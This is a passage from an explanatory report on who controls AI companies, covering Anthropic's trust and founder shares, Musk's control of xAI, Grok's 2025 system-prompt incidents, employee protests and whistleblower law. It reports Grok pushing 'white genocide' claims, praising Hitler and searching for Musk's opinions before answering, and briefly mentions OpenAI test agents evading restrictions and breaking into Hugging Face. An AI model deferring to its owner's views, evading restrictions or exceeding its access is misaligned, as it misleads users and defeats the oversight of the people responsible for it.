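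Much would also depend on the size of the majority required, which Zvi's summary does not give. Requiring employee consent stops the founders from changing the rules alone, but it protects the trust only when employees and founders disagree. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees backed Altman in 2023, so even a 90% threshold would not have stopped them.

### Five decisions

The division of power is easier to see in particular decisions. The row on a sale follows the usual Delaware rule for mergers, which requires approval from the board and from holders of a majority of the votes. The row on the trust depends on Zvi's reading.

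| Decision | Whose votes or orders suffice | Who cannot do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | Any four directors | The trust, the founders or the shareholders |
| Replace most of the directors | The trust, with the additional approval that one seat needs | The founders, whose share elects only three |
| Sell the company | Four directors, then the founders' share | The board, the founders, or a buyer of every Class A share |
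| Change the trust's powers | The founders and the employees together | The founders, or the public shareholders |
| Accept a government contract | The chief executive, unless the board objects | The trustees or the shareholders |

To replace the chief executive, the trust would first have to persuade its four directors. It could replace any who refused, but that would take time and alert everyone involved. The founders could not block the dismissal through their votes, since they fill only three seats. But the other six founders would still direct the Class F share, so they could choose up to three of the directors on the new chief executive's board.

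A sale needs the most agreement. Someone who bought every Class A share would own the larger part of the company but hold only 49.9% of the general vote. If the founders wanted to sell and the trust did not, the four Class T directors could refuse to approve the deal.

The government contract needs the least approval. A chief executive can sign one the same day without asking any trustee or shareholder, and can refuse one just as easily. Refusing can be expensive, as Anthropic learned when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Trustees who disliked the decision could only work through the board, and the customer might have been using the model for months by the time they had replaced enough directors to reverse it.

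### What the listing changed

The listing strengthened the founders most. Anthropic issued the Class F share immediately before completing the sale, so the founders had a guaranteed majority of the general vote as soon as public shareholders came in. The trust kept its board majority.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its IPO, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares in a private sale. Google and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic prevê ações de até US$ 78 em IPO*. Including the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, the total came to nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expects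 to keep about $117 billion.

Google and AMD had already promised some of this money. Google's $10 billion counted towards an earlier $20 billion financing commitment, reducing it to $10 billion, and AMD's purchase also fulfilled part of an earlier commitment. Anthropic got the cash immediately and no longer has to meet the conditions attached to it.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The money raised makes business pressure easier to resist for a while, because the company can cover the roughly $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026 without going back to investors. But its longer-term commitments come to roughly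 $900 billion, nearly all for computing. Amodei has said that he hopes to borrow in future, and lenders can set conditions without having voting rights.

The listing also made Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, because one holder, the trust, elects most of the board. Controlled companies are exempt from some requirements, including that their nominating committee be independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

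### Why the valuations conflict

Press reports in the same month valued Anthropic at anywhere from about $1 trillion to $2 trillion because they used different share prices and counted different shares. At the top of the planned price range, International Business Times' *Anthropic Sets $70 to $78 IPO Price Range* puts the value at about $1 trillion for the shares outstanding after the sale, or $1.405 trillion if employees' stock options and restricted stock are included. The second figure implies about 18 billion shares. The filing that month showed 13.09 billion outstanding, and the enlarged sale brought this to roughly 13.3 billion. The table applies both counts to the later prices.

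| Share price | Value of shares outstanding | Value including employees' options and restricted stock |
|---|---|---|
| $78, top of the planned range | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| $83, offer price | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade on 19 November | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| $97.17, close on 19 November | $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| $88.91, close on 20 November | $1.2 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

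The headline figure of $2 trillion therefore combines the larger count with the highest of these prices. Market value usually means the price multiplied by the shares outstanding, which made Anthropic worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day. The price had barely recovered a week later, when Anthropic's finance chief sold shares at about $90 to $92 (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Valuations in private funding rounds usually include options, so that figure is more fairly compared with the $1.5 trillion at the offer price.

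The same confusion affects the ownership figures. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic, which fits the larger share count. The percentages for Amazon and Google use the smaller count, and on that basis the founders' holdings, including some options, come to about 13%.

### Entrenchment, wealth and a family tie

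In June 2026 the worry was that investors would have too much power, an objection from Harvard Law reported in Gioino's (2026) *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The founders' share largely resolved that worry but led to the opposite complaint, that shareholders can no longer remove founders who run the company badly. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, Anthropic concedes part of this in its prospectus, warning that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a tender offer or an attempt to remove directors, and that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

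The company argues that its mission sometimes requires decisions that cost shareholders money, and that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* adds that the plan spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrates it in Musk. The other founders could restrain one who goes wrong, but all seven left OpenAI together and have stayed united for five years, so outsiders should not count on them to disagree. A better reply to the charge of entrenchment is that the founders do not choose most of the board. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the design to that of the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors. At Anthropic, the trust with that power is supposed to be independent of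 the founders.

Critics can also point to the founders' wealth. Their holdings were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, or about $20 billion each, and each $1 change in the share price changes a founder's wealth by around $240 million. Delaying a profitable model would cost them more than almost anyone. The founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. This weakens their financial motive, but it need not reduce their power, because the 50.1% does not shrink as they give shares away. Donating shares doesn't always mean giving up the votes either. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

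Daniela Amodei chairs the board, works under her brother as president, and sits on the committee that handles nominations. This family tie is probably less of a problem than it looks. The committee is told in advance whom the trustees intend to appoint, which gives the founders a chance to lobby against a candidate, but it has no vote on the appointment, and Nasdaq's rules allow her to serve. The tie matters more inside Founder LLC, where the siblings need only two of the other five founders to direct the majority vote.

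The most serious doubt concerns the trust, because the replies to the other objections depend on it. Its designers called it "a kind of modest experiment", and nobody has seen it prevail in an open conflict with the founders. The trustees used their power to appoint Narasimhan to the board in April 2026. But the company publicly welcomed that appointment, so it shows little about what would happen if the trustees chose someone the founders opposed.

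A crisis like OpenAI's would be a harder test of Anthropic's trust. OpenAI's staff had no formal power over the board, so they had to threaten to resign. If Zvi's reading is correct, Anthropic's employees could instead vote with the founders to weaken the trust. Israel may have been right that Anthropic would not go through a five-day crisis like that, but the trust could still lose a dispute with the founders and employees.

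## xAI and Meta: companies that answer to one founder

xAI makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to SpaceX. Elon Musk can use his majority of the general vote there without anyone else's agreement, whereas most of Anthropic's seven founders have to agree before they can use theirs.

### Musk's votes and his board

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* (2026), the version of its prospectus dated 3 June, put Musk's share of the votes after the stock-market listing at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks used their full option to buy extra shares. SpaceX (2026) later announced that they had. Press figures differ by a few points, but not by enough to change who wins a vote.

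Some of these votes come from about 1.3 billion ten-vote shares that Musk can already vote but has not yet earned. He gets their economic value only if SpaceX meets certain goals. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Could Gain 56% Voting Control in $3.5T SpaceX-Tesla Merger* lists a Mars colony of a million people among the aims of his pay plan. Without these shares, he would still have about 78% of the votes.

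Musk could also sell most of his stock and stay in charge. A ten-vote share normally becomes a one-vote share when its owner sells it. If the other holders of ten-vote shares kept theirs, he could sell nearly three-quarters of his holding and still have a majority of all votes, with about 12% of the company's shares. He would need even fewer shares to keep control of the board, because the ten-vote shares elect 51% of the directors no matter how few of those shares remain. Other people own about 477 million ten-vote shares. If Musk kept slightly more than that, which is under 4% of the company, he could still choose most of the board and block his own dismissal.

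SpaceX planned to list with eight directors. Holders of the ten-vote shares elect 51% of the board, rounded up to five seats, and they elected Musk, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell, the investors Antonio Gracias and Luke Nosek, and Donald Harrison, an executive at Google. All shareholders vote on the other three seats, but Musk, who has a majority of the votes, decides those too. Those seats went to the investors Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson.

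SpaceX classes five of its eight directors as independent under Nasdaq's rules, all except Musk, Shotwell and Gracias. Ehrenpreis is also a director of Musk's car company Tesla, and Jurvetson was one for eleven years. Directors like these may give Musk honest advice, but they keep their seats only as long as he wants them to. Shareholders who object can't outvote him, and SpaceX warns that its bylaws require arbitration for some of their legal claims.

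Musk also has technical control over Grok. Cloud providers can switch off most AI companies' models, but SpaceX owns the data centres that run Grok. It also owns X, the social network where many people use Grok. Musk has some power over a competitor, too, because SpaceX rents Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia chips. After the first three months, either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

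### The public benefit status that disappeared

When Musk founded xAI in 2023, he registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required an outsider to assess its compliance every year, and the company had to publish a report on its public impact.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024, when it was little more than a year old. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites state records, which CNBC reported on only the following year. As late as May 2025, Musk's lawyers in his suit against OpenAI were still describing xAI as a benefit corporation.

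OpenAI spent about a year negotiating with two attorneys general before it could restructure. xAI had never been a charity, so it faced no such supervision. Keeping the status it lost would not have stopped anyone from changing Grok's behaviour, but an outside assessment for 2025 would at least have given xAI an occasion to explain publicly what happened to Grok that year.

### Grok in 2025

xAI's servers insert a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see, before each user's message. Changing it doesn't require changing the model's weights, so a new line can affect the next reply.

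At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for the Grok account that answers posts on X. For a few hours, Grok repeatedly mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then wrote about attacks on white farmers.

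xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It had offered the same explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) noted. The company said an employee had got around its review process, but did not name the person. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims about white farmers himself, though there is no public evidence that he ordered the change.

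In response, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. IT-Online quotes xAI's promise that the public could review and comment on every change. xAI had corrected the prompt before publishing it, so the published version did not include the line that had caused the trouble.

In July, days before xAI launched Grok 4, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*. This time outsiders could read the published prompt, and they found a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. xAI deleted the instruction.

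In its apology, the company gave a different cause. It said an update to other code had brought back old instructions, which for 16 hours made Grok imitate the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. If that is right, the published prompt did not contain all the instructions Grok was following.

Users of Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder reported similar searches for questions about abortion, free speech and immigration.

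Grok had no published instruction to search for Musk's views. A forum discussion, *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion on controversial questions*, quotes the relevant part of the prompt, which called for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" and did not mention Musk. xAI said that Grok, when asked what it thought, inferred that it should match its maker's views and searched for them. The company changed the prompt and said the searches had stopped. The explanation is plausible because Musk's name often appears next to xAI's in the public text used to train models. It also implies that an owner's views can influence a model without an order from anyone. Users could see the searches, so this was not a deliberately hidden loyalty.

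### A rule that one person can change

The change of 14 May apparently needed only one employee with access, and it affected everyone who asked the account a question until xAI reversed it. xAI already had a review process, but its systems let someone bypass it. A law needs the votes of a legislature, which usually debates it in public, and a board decision needs a majority of the directors, with the minutes recording it.

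After that incident, xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. This is a sensible precaution against an employee acting alone, but it does much less to constrain the owner, who can replace reviewers who refuse to approve what he wants.

Publishing the prompts helps more, because strangers can read them and complain. But outsiders can't check that the servers use the published text, and the text doesn't show what a model learned in training. People noticed these episodes because they were obvious. A user who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South Africa knows that something is wrong. But the published prompt for Grok 4 also included a deliberate instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and someone reading a single answer would have little chance of noticing its effect.

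Any company that runs a chatbot could do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic also write instructions that users don't see, and their staff can make mistakes or abuse their access. But at xAI, no director, trustee or shareholder can overrule the owner if he wants a change.

### Zuckerberg's argument for wide access

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has similar control with a smaller stake. He owns about 13% of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). As at SpaceX, the difference comes from shares with ten votes each.

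On 28 July 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay about who should have the most powerful AI. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he argues that making "personal superintelligence" broadly available protects people from a future that a handful of companies and governments control. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. On this view, a person with their own powerful AI depends less on the few organisations that would otherwise have one.

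Dario Amodei of Anthropic had taken nearly the opposite position the day before. He called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build powerful models with public weights. He worries more that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Both dangers are real, and the choice between the two policies depends largely on how much damage one malicious user could do with a copy of a powerful model.

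Zuckerberg's argument is strongest when Meta publishes a model's weights, as it did with Llama, because he then gives up control over that model for good. But most people don't own computers that can run a very large model, so they would still rely on some company's servers.

The argument is much weaker if "broadly available" means a cheap assistant that runs on Meta's own machines. Users would get a useful tool, but Zuckerberg would still decide how it behaves. Grok was broadly available in May 2025, which is why one changed line reached so many people.

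Zuckerberg also decides whether Meta publishes its next model. Meta signed an industry letter supporting open weights that July, but the letter doesn't oblige it to publish anything. Someone who thinks a few people shouldn't control AI has equally good reason to want open weights and to object to one man having 60% of Meta's votes.

### Does founder control work?

The financial case for founder control is fairly strong. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Part of the gap may be because investors accept weak voting rights only from companies they already expect to do well. Three years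 is also too short to show what happens when a founder's judgement declines and nobody can replace him.

A founder with a secure majority can also spend money on projects that may take decades to pay off. Musk's plans for Mars and for data centres in space are extreme examples. Such a founder could also delay a dangerous model, or release one, over shareholders' objections. Fortune reported that critics of SpaceX's structure, including overseers of large investment funds who wrote to the company, object that other shareholders bear most of the financial risk but have no effective say.

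When one person controls both companies in a deal, it can go through quickly, but the other shareholders have good reason to ask whether the price was fair. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both as transactions between companies "under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller.

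A merger with Tesla would be a harder case, because Musk has only about 20% of Tesla's votes. He disclosed in October 2026 that both boards had set up special committees to examine a merger. The companies have not agreed on terms, but analysts at Barclays estimate that he would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes.

Supporters also say that the public knows whom to hold responsible. This has sometimes been true of Musk. In 2018 he settled with the US securities regulator over his posts about taking Tesla private, paid a $20 million penalty and had to step down as Tesla's chairman for three years. In March 2026 a jury found him liable for two misleading statements while he was buying Twitter (now X), and he has challenged the verdict. In both cases a law covered what he had said, and someone outside his companies could enforce it.

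Knowing who is responsible is useful only if somebody can act on it. After the Grok episodes, everyone knew who owned xAI, but little changed as a result. The company blamed an unnamed employee in May and faulty code in July. If something worse happened today, SpaceX's shareholders could not dismiss Musk.

In 2024 Musk wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes before building it into a leader in AI and robotics. He described that share as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". By October 2025 he was publicly worried that Tesla could oust him after he had helped build a "robot army". That worry is a serious argument for founder control, because whoever removes a founder takes over what he built and may use it worse than he would. But a secure majority equally protects a founder who turns out to be the wrong person to be in charge.

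## Employees: petitions, refusals and whistleblowing

A founder who controls every vote still needs engineers to train and run the models. Employees at most AI companies have no formal say in how the company is run, but they can petition, refuse tasks, resign, or tell outsiders what they know. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated by threatening to leave together, with the support of the company's largest investor. Employees have a harder time getting their company to turn down work, as two protests at Google show.

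### Project Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever "build warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018). About 4,000 people eventually signed. About a dozen resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) described as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

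Google insisted that the work was non-offensive. But on 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. She reportedly said the backlash had been bad for the company (Android Authority, *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash*, 2018). If she did, her remark is fairly direct evidence that the protest caused the decision.

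Staff had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately. Common Dreams (2018) reported that Google planned instead to let it run out in 2019. Amazon and Microsoft later took over the drone analysis for the Pentagon.

The protest also led Google to publish AI principles, which ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Management had written this pledge and could delete it without asking anyone, which it did in February 2025. Google's James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said the principles needed updating because the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018. In the new text, quoted by the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law.

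### The letters of 2026

Staff at Google and OpenAI organised again in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of the two rival companies urged their own leaders to refuse as well. More than 200 had signed by 27 February (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026).

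More than 30 employees, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that blacklisting a leading American AI company would harm the country's whole AI industry. The brief had some credibility because its signatories worked for competitors that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Employees of both companies also supported Anthropic's challenge in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which rejected it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

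OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, resigned in protest. Customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Employees deserve some credit for this, though their influence is hard to separate from that of customers.

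At Google, nearly 600 employees signed another letter when news of a similar deal leaked in April. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff it "proudly" works with the military. Under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) say this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

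Three DeepMind researchers then resigned over the military contracts: Alex Turner in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori in October. There is no public sign that Google changed the terms.

### Why Google did not back down again

The April 2026 letter eventually gathered around a thousand signatures, a quarter of the number in 2018, although Google's workforce had roughly doubled. Google had also made it harder to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some staff did not know about the letter, or even about the deal.

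The work had also changed. Maven required engineers to build something for the Pentagon, which they could refuse to do. Gemini, Google's main AI model, is a general-purpose system, so a researcher who improves its reasoning for students also improves it for the military. That researcher can't refuse the military work without giving up the job.

Refusal had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 its staff had asked it to give up one contract, but by 2026 they were asking it to risk losing government contracts and being designated a supply-chain risk, as had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms.

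### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies appealed to the US government rather than to their employers. In a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", they asked it to "support an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. Their main fear is that AI will soon automate AI research, and that progress will then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

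The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). They included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Willison noted that the total later reached 1,324.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

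A petition that the chief executive signs is poor evidence of employees' power over the chief executive. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". The signatories answer that any company or country that slows down alone loses out to competitors. This is a good argument about a long slowdown, but companies can manage short ones, as OpenAI had just done by pausing its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Others asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The statement calls for an international effort for this reason, but it doesn't explain how to get China to agree.

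Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the statement understated the danger. Zvi replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the mild wording allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. It also allowed the companies to endorse the statement without changing what they were doing.

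### Where the leverage comes from

Brookings' *Researchers United*, an essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that the people who build AI have more power than their chief executives. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number has grown, but standout researchers still earn $5 million or more a year, and a company that loses them can't quickly train replacements.

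Employees also know things that outsiders don't. They see a model before anyone else, and they know which safety measures work and which are written down but mostly not followed. They can use this knowledge without confronting anyone, by choosing what to test or whom to hire.

The threat to leave is much stronger when people make it together. The essay concedes that others will replace those who resign, and that a single employee may not be able to stop a release. The three DeepMind researchers left one at a time over about five months. Before resigning, Kirsch and Liguori had both signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Liguori concluded that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview quoted by HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

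The essay goes too far when it calls AI staff society's "first line of defense and its last". It dates from early 2025, before Google signed its Pentagon contract over its own researchers' objections. Many staff do have less incentive than executives to maximise the share price, as the essay says, but OpenAI's employees had a share sale at stake when they demanded Altman's return.

### What weakens it

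Much of the pay at AI companies comes in shares, which employees typically earn over several years. Employees who resign early give up the shares they have not yet earned. If they stay and keep quiet, they continue to earn shares, which may rise in value because of a contract they dislike.

Employment contracts also restrict what employees can say. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, under exit terms that put their vested shares at risk. The company dropped the practice after the press exposed it.

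*Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, in International Business Times UK, reports that Liguori spoke to the BBC despite contractual restrictions and said colleagues feared retaliation. Google replies that it prohibits retaliation and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" chose to remain anonymous, even though two of the largest employers supported the statement.

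In 2024 Google also fired US employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, the contract under which it and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to Israel. Liguori said she first learned of the contract from news of the firings, so firing protesters can draw attention to their cause.

In the long run, automation may affect employees' power more than any of this. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Writing code is only part of an AI researcher's work, and people still decide what to build. But the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" expect AI to take over much more of the research. That would remove most of their own bargaining power, because a company that needed only 50 people to train its next model would need only those 50 to cooperate.

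### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws stop employers from punishing people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but they don't give those people a say in the company's decisions.

| | California | Proposed US federal law | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025 | Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026 |
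| Whom it protects | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal the technology, and failures to respond to serious dangers | Breaches of the AI Act |
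| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers who can act | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or superiors | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |

California law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must let employees covered by the law report concerns anonymously inside the company.

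Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed in June 2026 that the company's test agents kept getting around their restrictions. California's AI law would have protected her for telling the attorney general if her job was to manage such risks and she had good reason to expect a catastrophe on the scale the law covers. A colleague in sales who saw the same records would have had to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegal conduct, and testing a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal.

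The federal bill would cover both of them if the company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It would also prevent employers from making staff sign away these rights in contracts.

These protections do little for the complaint that Google's staff had. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. An employee who thinks a lawful Pentagon contract is wrong therefore has little to report under either law, and disclosing classified details could be a crime. DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, and British law protects reports of crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety, but would not usually cover a moral objection to a customer.

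### Board seats, councils and votes

The Brookings essay suggests that staff could press for an elected representative on the board. A single employee director would lose most contested votes but would see the board's papers and could warn the other directors before they made a mistake. Such a director could probably have told OpenAI's board how the staff would react to Altman's dismissal. But directors must keep board business confidential, so an employee director could not tell the staff about a contract under negotiation. At a company like SpaceX, the founder could also remove the employee director unless the charter prevented it.

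The essay also suggests a works council, an elected staff body that management must inform and consult. Germany's councils can block some decisions about working conditions, such as how an employer monitors its staff, but they can't choose the company's customers. A council at Google might at least have learned about the Pentagon deal before the press did.

DeepMind's London staff are trying to form a union. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members there voted to seek recognition, according to the union (Fortune, 2026). The figure excludes staff who hadn't joined. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through a mediator. On 12 November the union and its partner, Unite, asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union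 Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that about 1,000 employees would qualify for membership and that the result would legally bind Google.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Winning the ballot might not give them that right. British law obliges an employer to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and holiday, and Google named the same subjects when it refused recognition, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google could refuse to discuss weapons. The union would still make it easier for staff to act together, which the three researchers who resigned could not do.

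A company could also give its staff a vote on certain decisions. Anthropic's Class E shares do this for a few matters, though not for choosing customers. Classified contracts would be hard to put to a vote, because most of the voters could not read them. A vote on general rules would be more practical. For example, Google could have required its employees' consent before deleting the weapons pledge.

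### Do employees have the right to decide?

Nobody elected these employees, and the best paid of them earn more in a year than most people do in a lifetime. Altman made a similar objection in March 2026, when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Engineers who withhold a model from an elected government could be criticized on the same grounds.

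Critics also suspect that AI staff lean heavily toward one political side. Campaign donations are a poor test of this, because they leave out everyone who doesn't give and reveal little about a donor's views on autonomous weapons. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" included Dean Ball, who had advised Donald Trump's White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised Joe Biden's. The statement therefore appealed to people from both sides, though two signatories are little evidence of the others' politics.

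A petition may not represent the company's own staff. Zvi quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn may overstate the size of these companies. If OpenAI has about 4,500 employees, as other reports suggest, its share was closer to 8%. Even so, most employees did not sign, and they may have been opposed, afraid or indifferent.

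Defenders of employee power can reply that staff need only a veto, not control of the company. This reply works well for one person's refusal, because an engineer who won't work on targeting makes no decision for anyone else, and the government can look for another supplier, as it did after Maven. A collective veto is harder to justify, because if the few hundred people who can build the best models all refused, an elected government might have no good alternative.

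A staff veto does not always favour caution, as when OpenAI's staff in effect vetoed Altman's dismissal. A formal veto is therefore easiest to defend when it protects limits the company has already published, since employees may have joined because of them. It would also need a secret ballot of the whole workforce, so that people who are afraid to sign a petition and people who disagree with it could all vote.

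## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In February 2026 Anthropic itself, rather than its staff, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The US government responded by banning Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one in August and losing in the other in September.

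### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

The Pentagon and Anthropic had worked together well before the dispute. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, through other companies' platforms. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was also the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

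Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited the two uses later in dispute.

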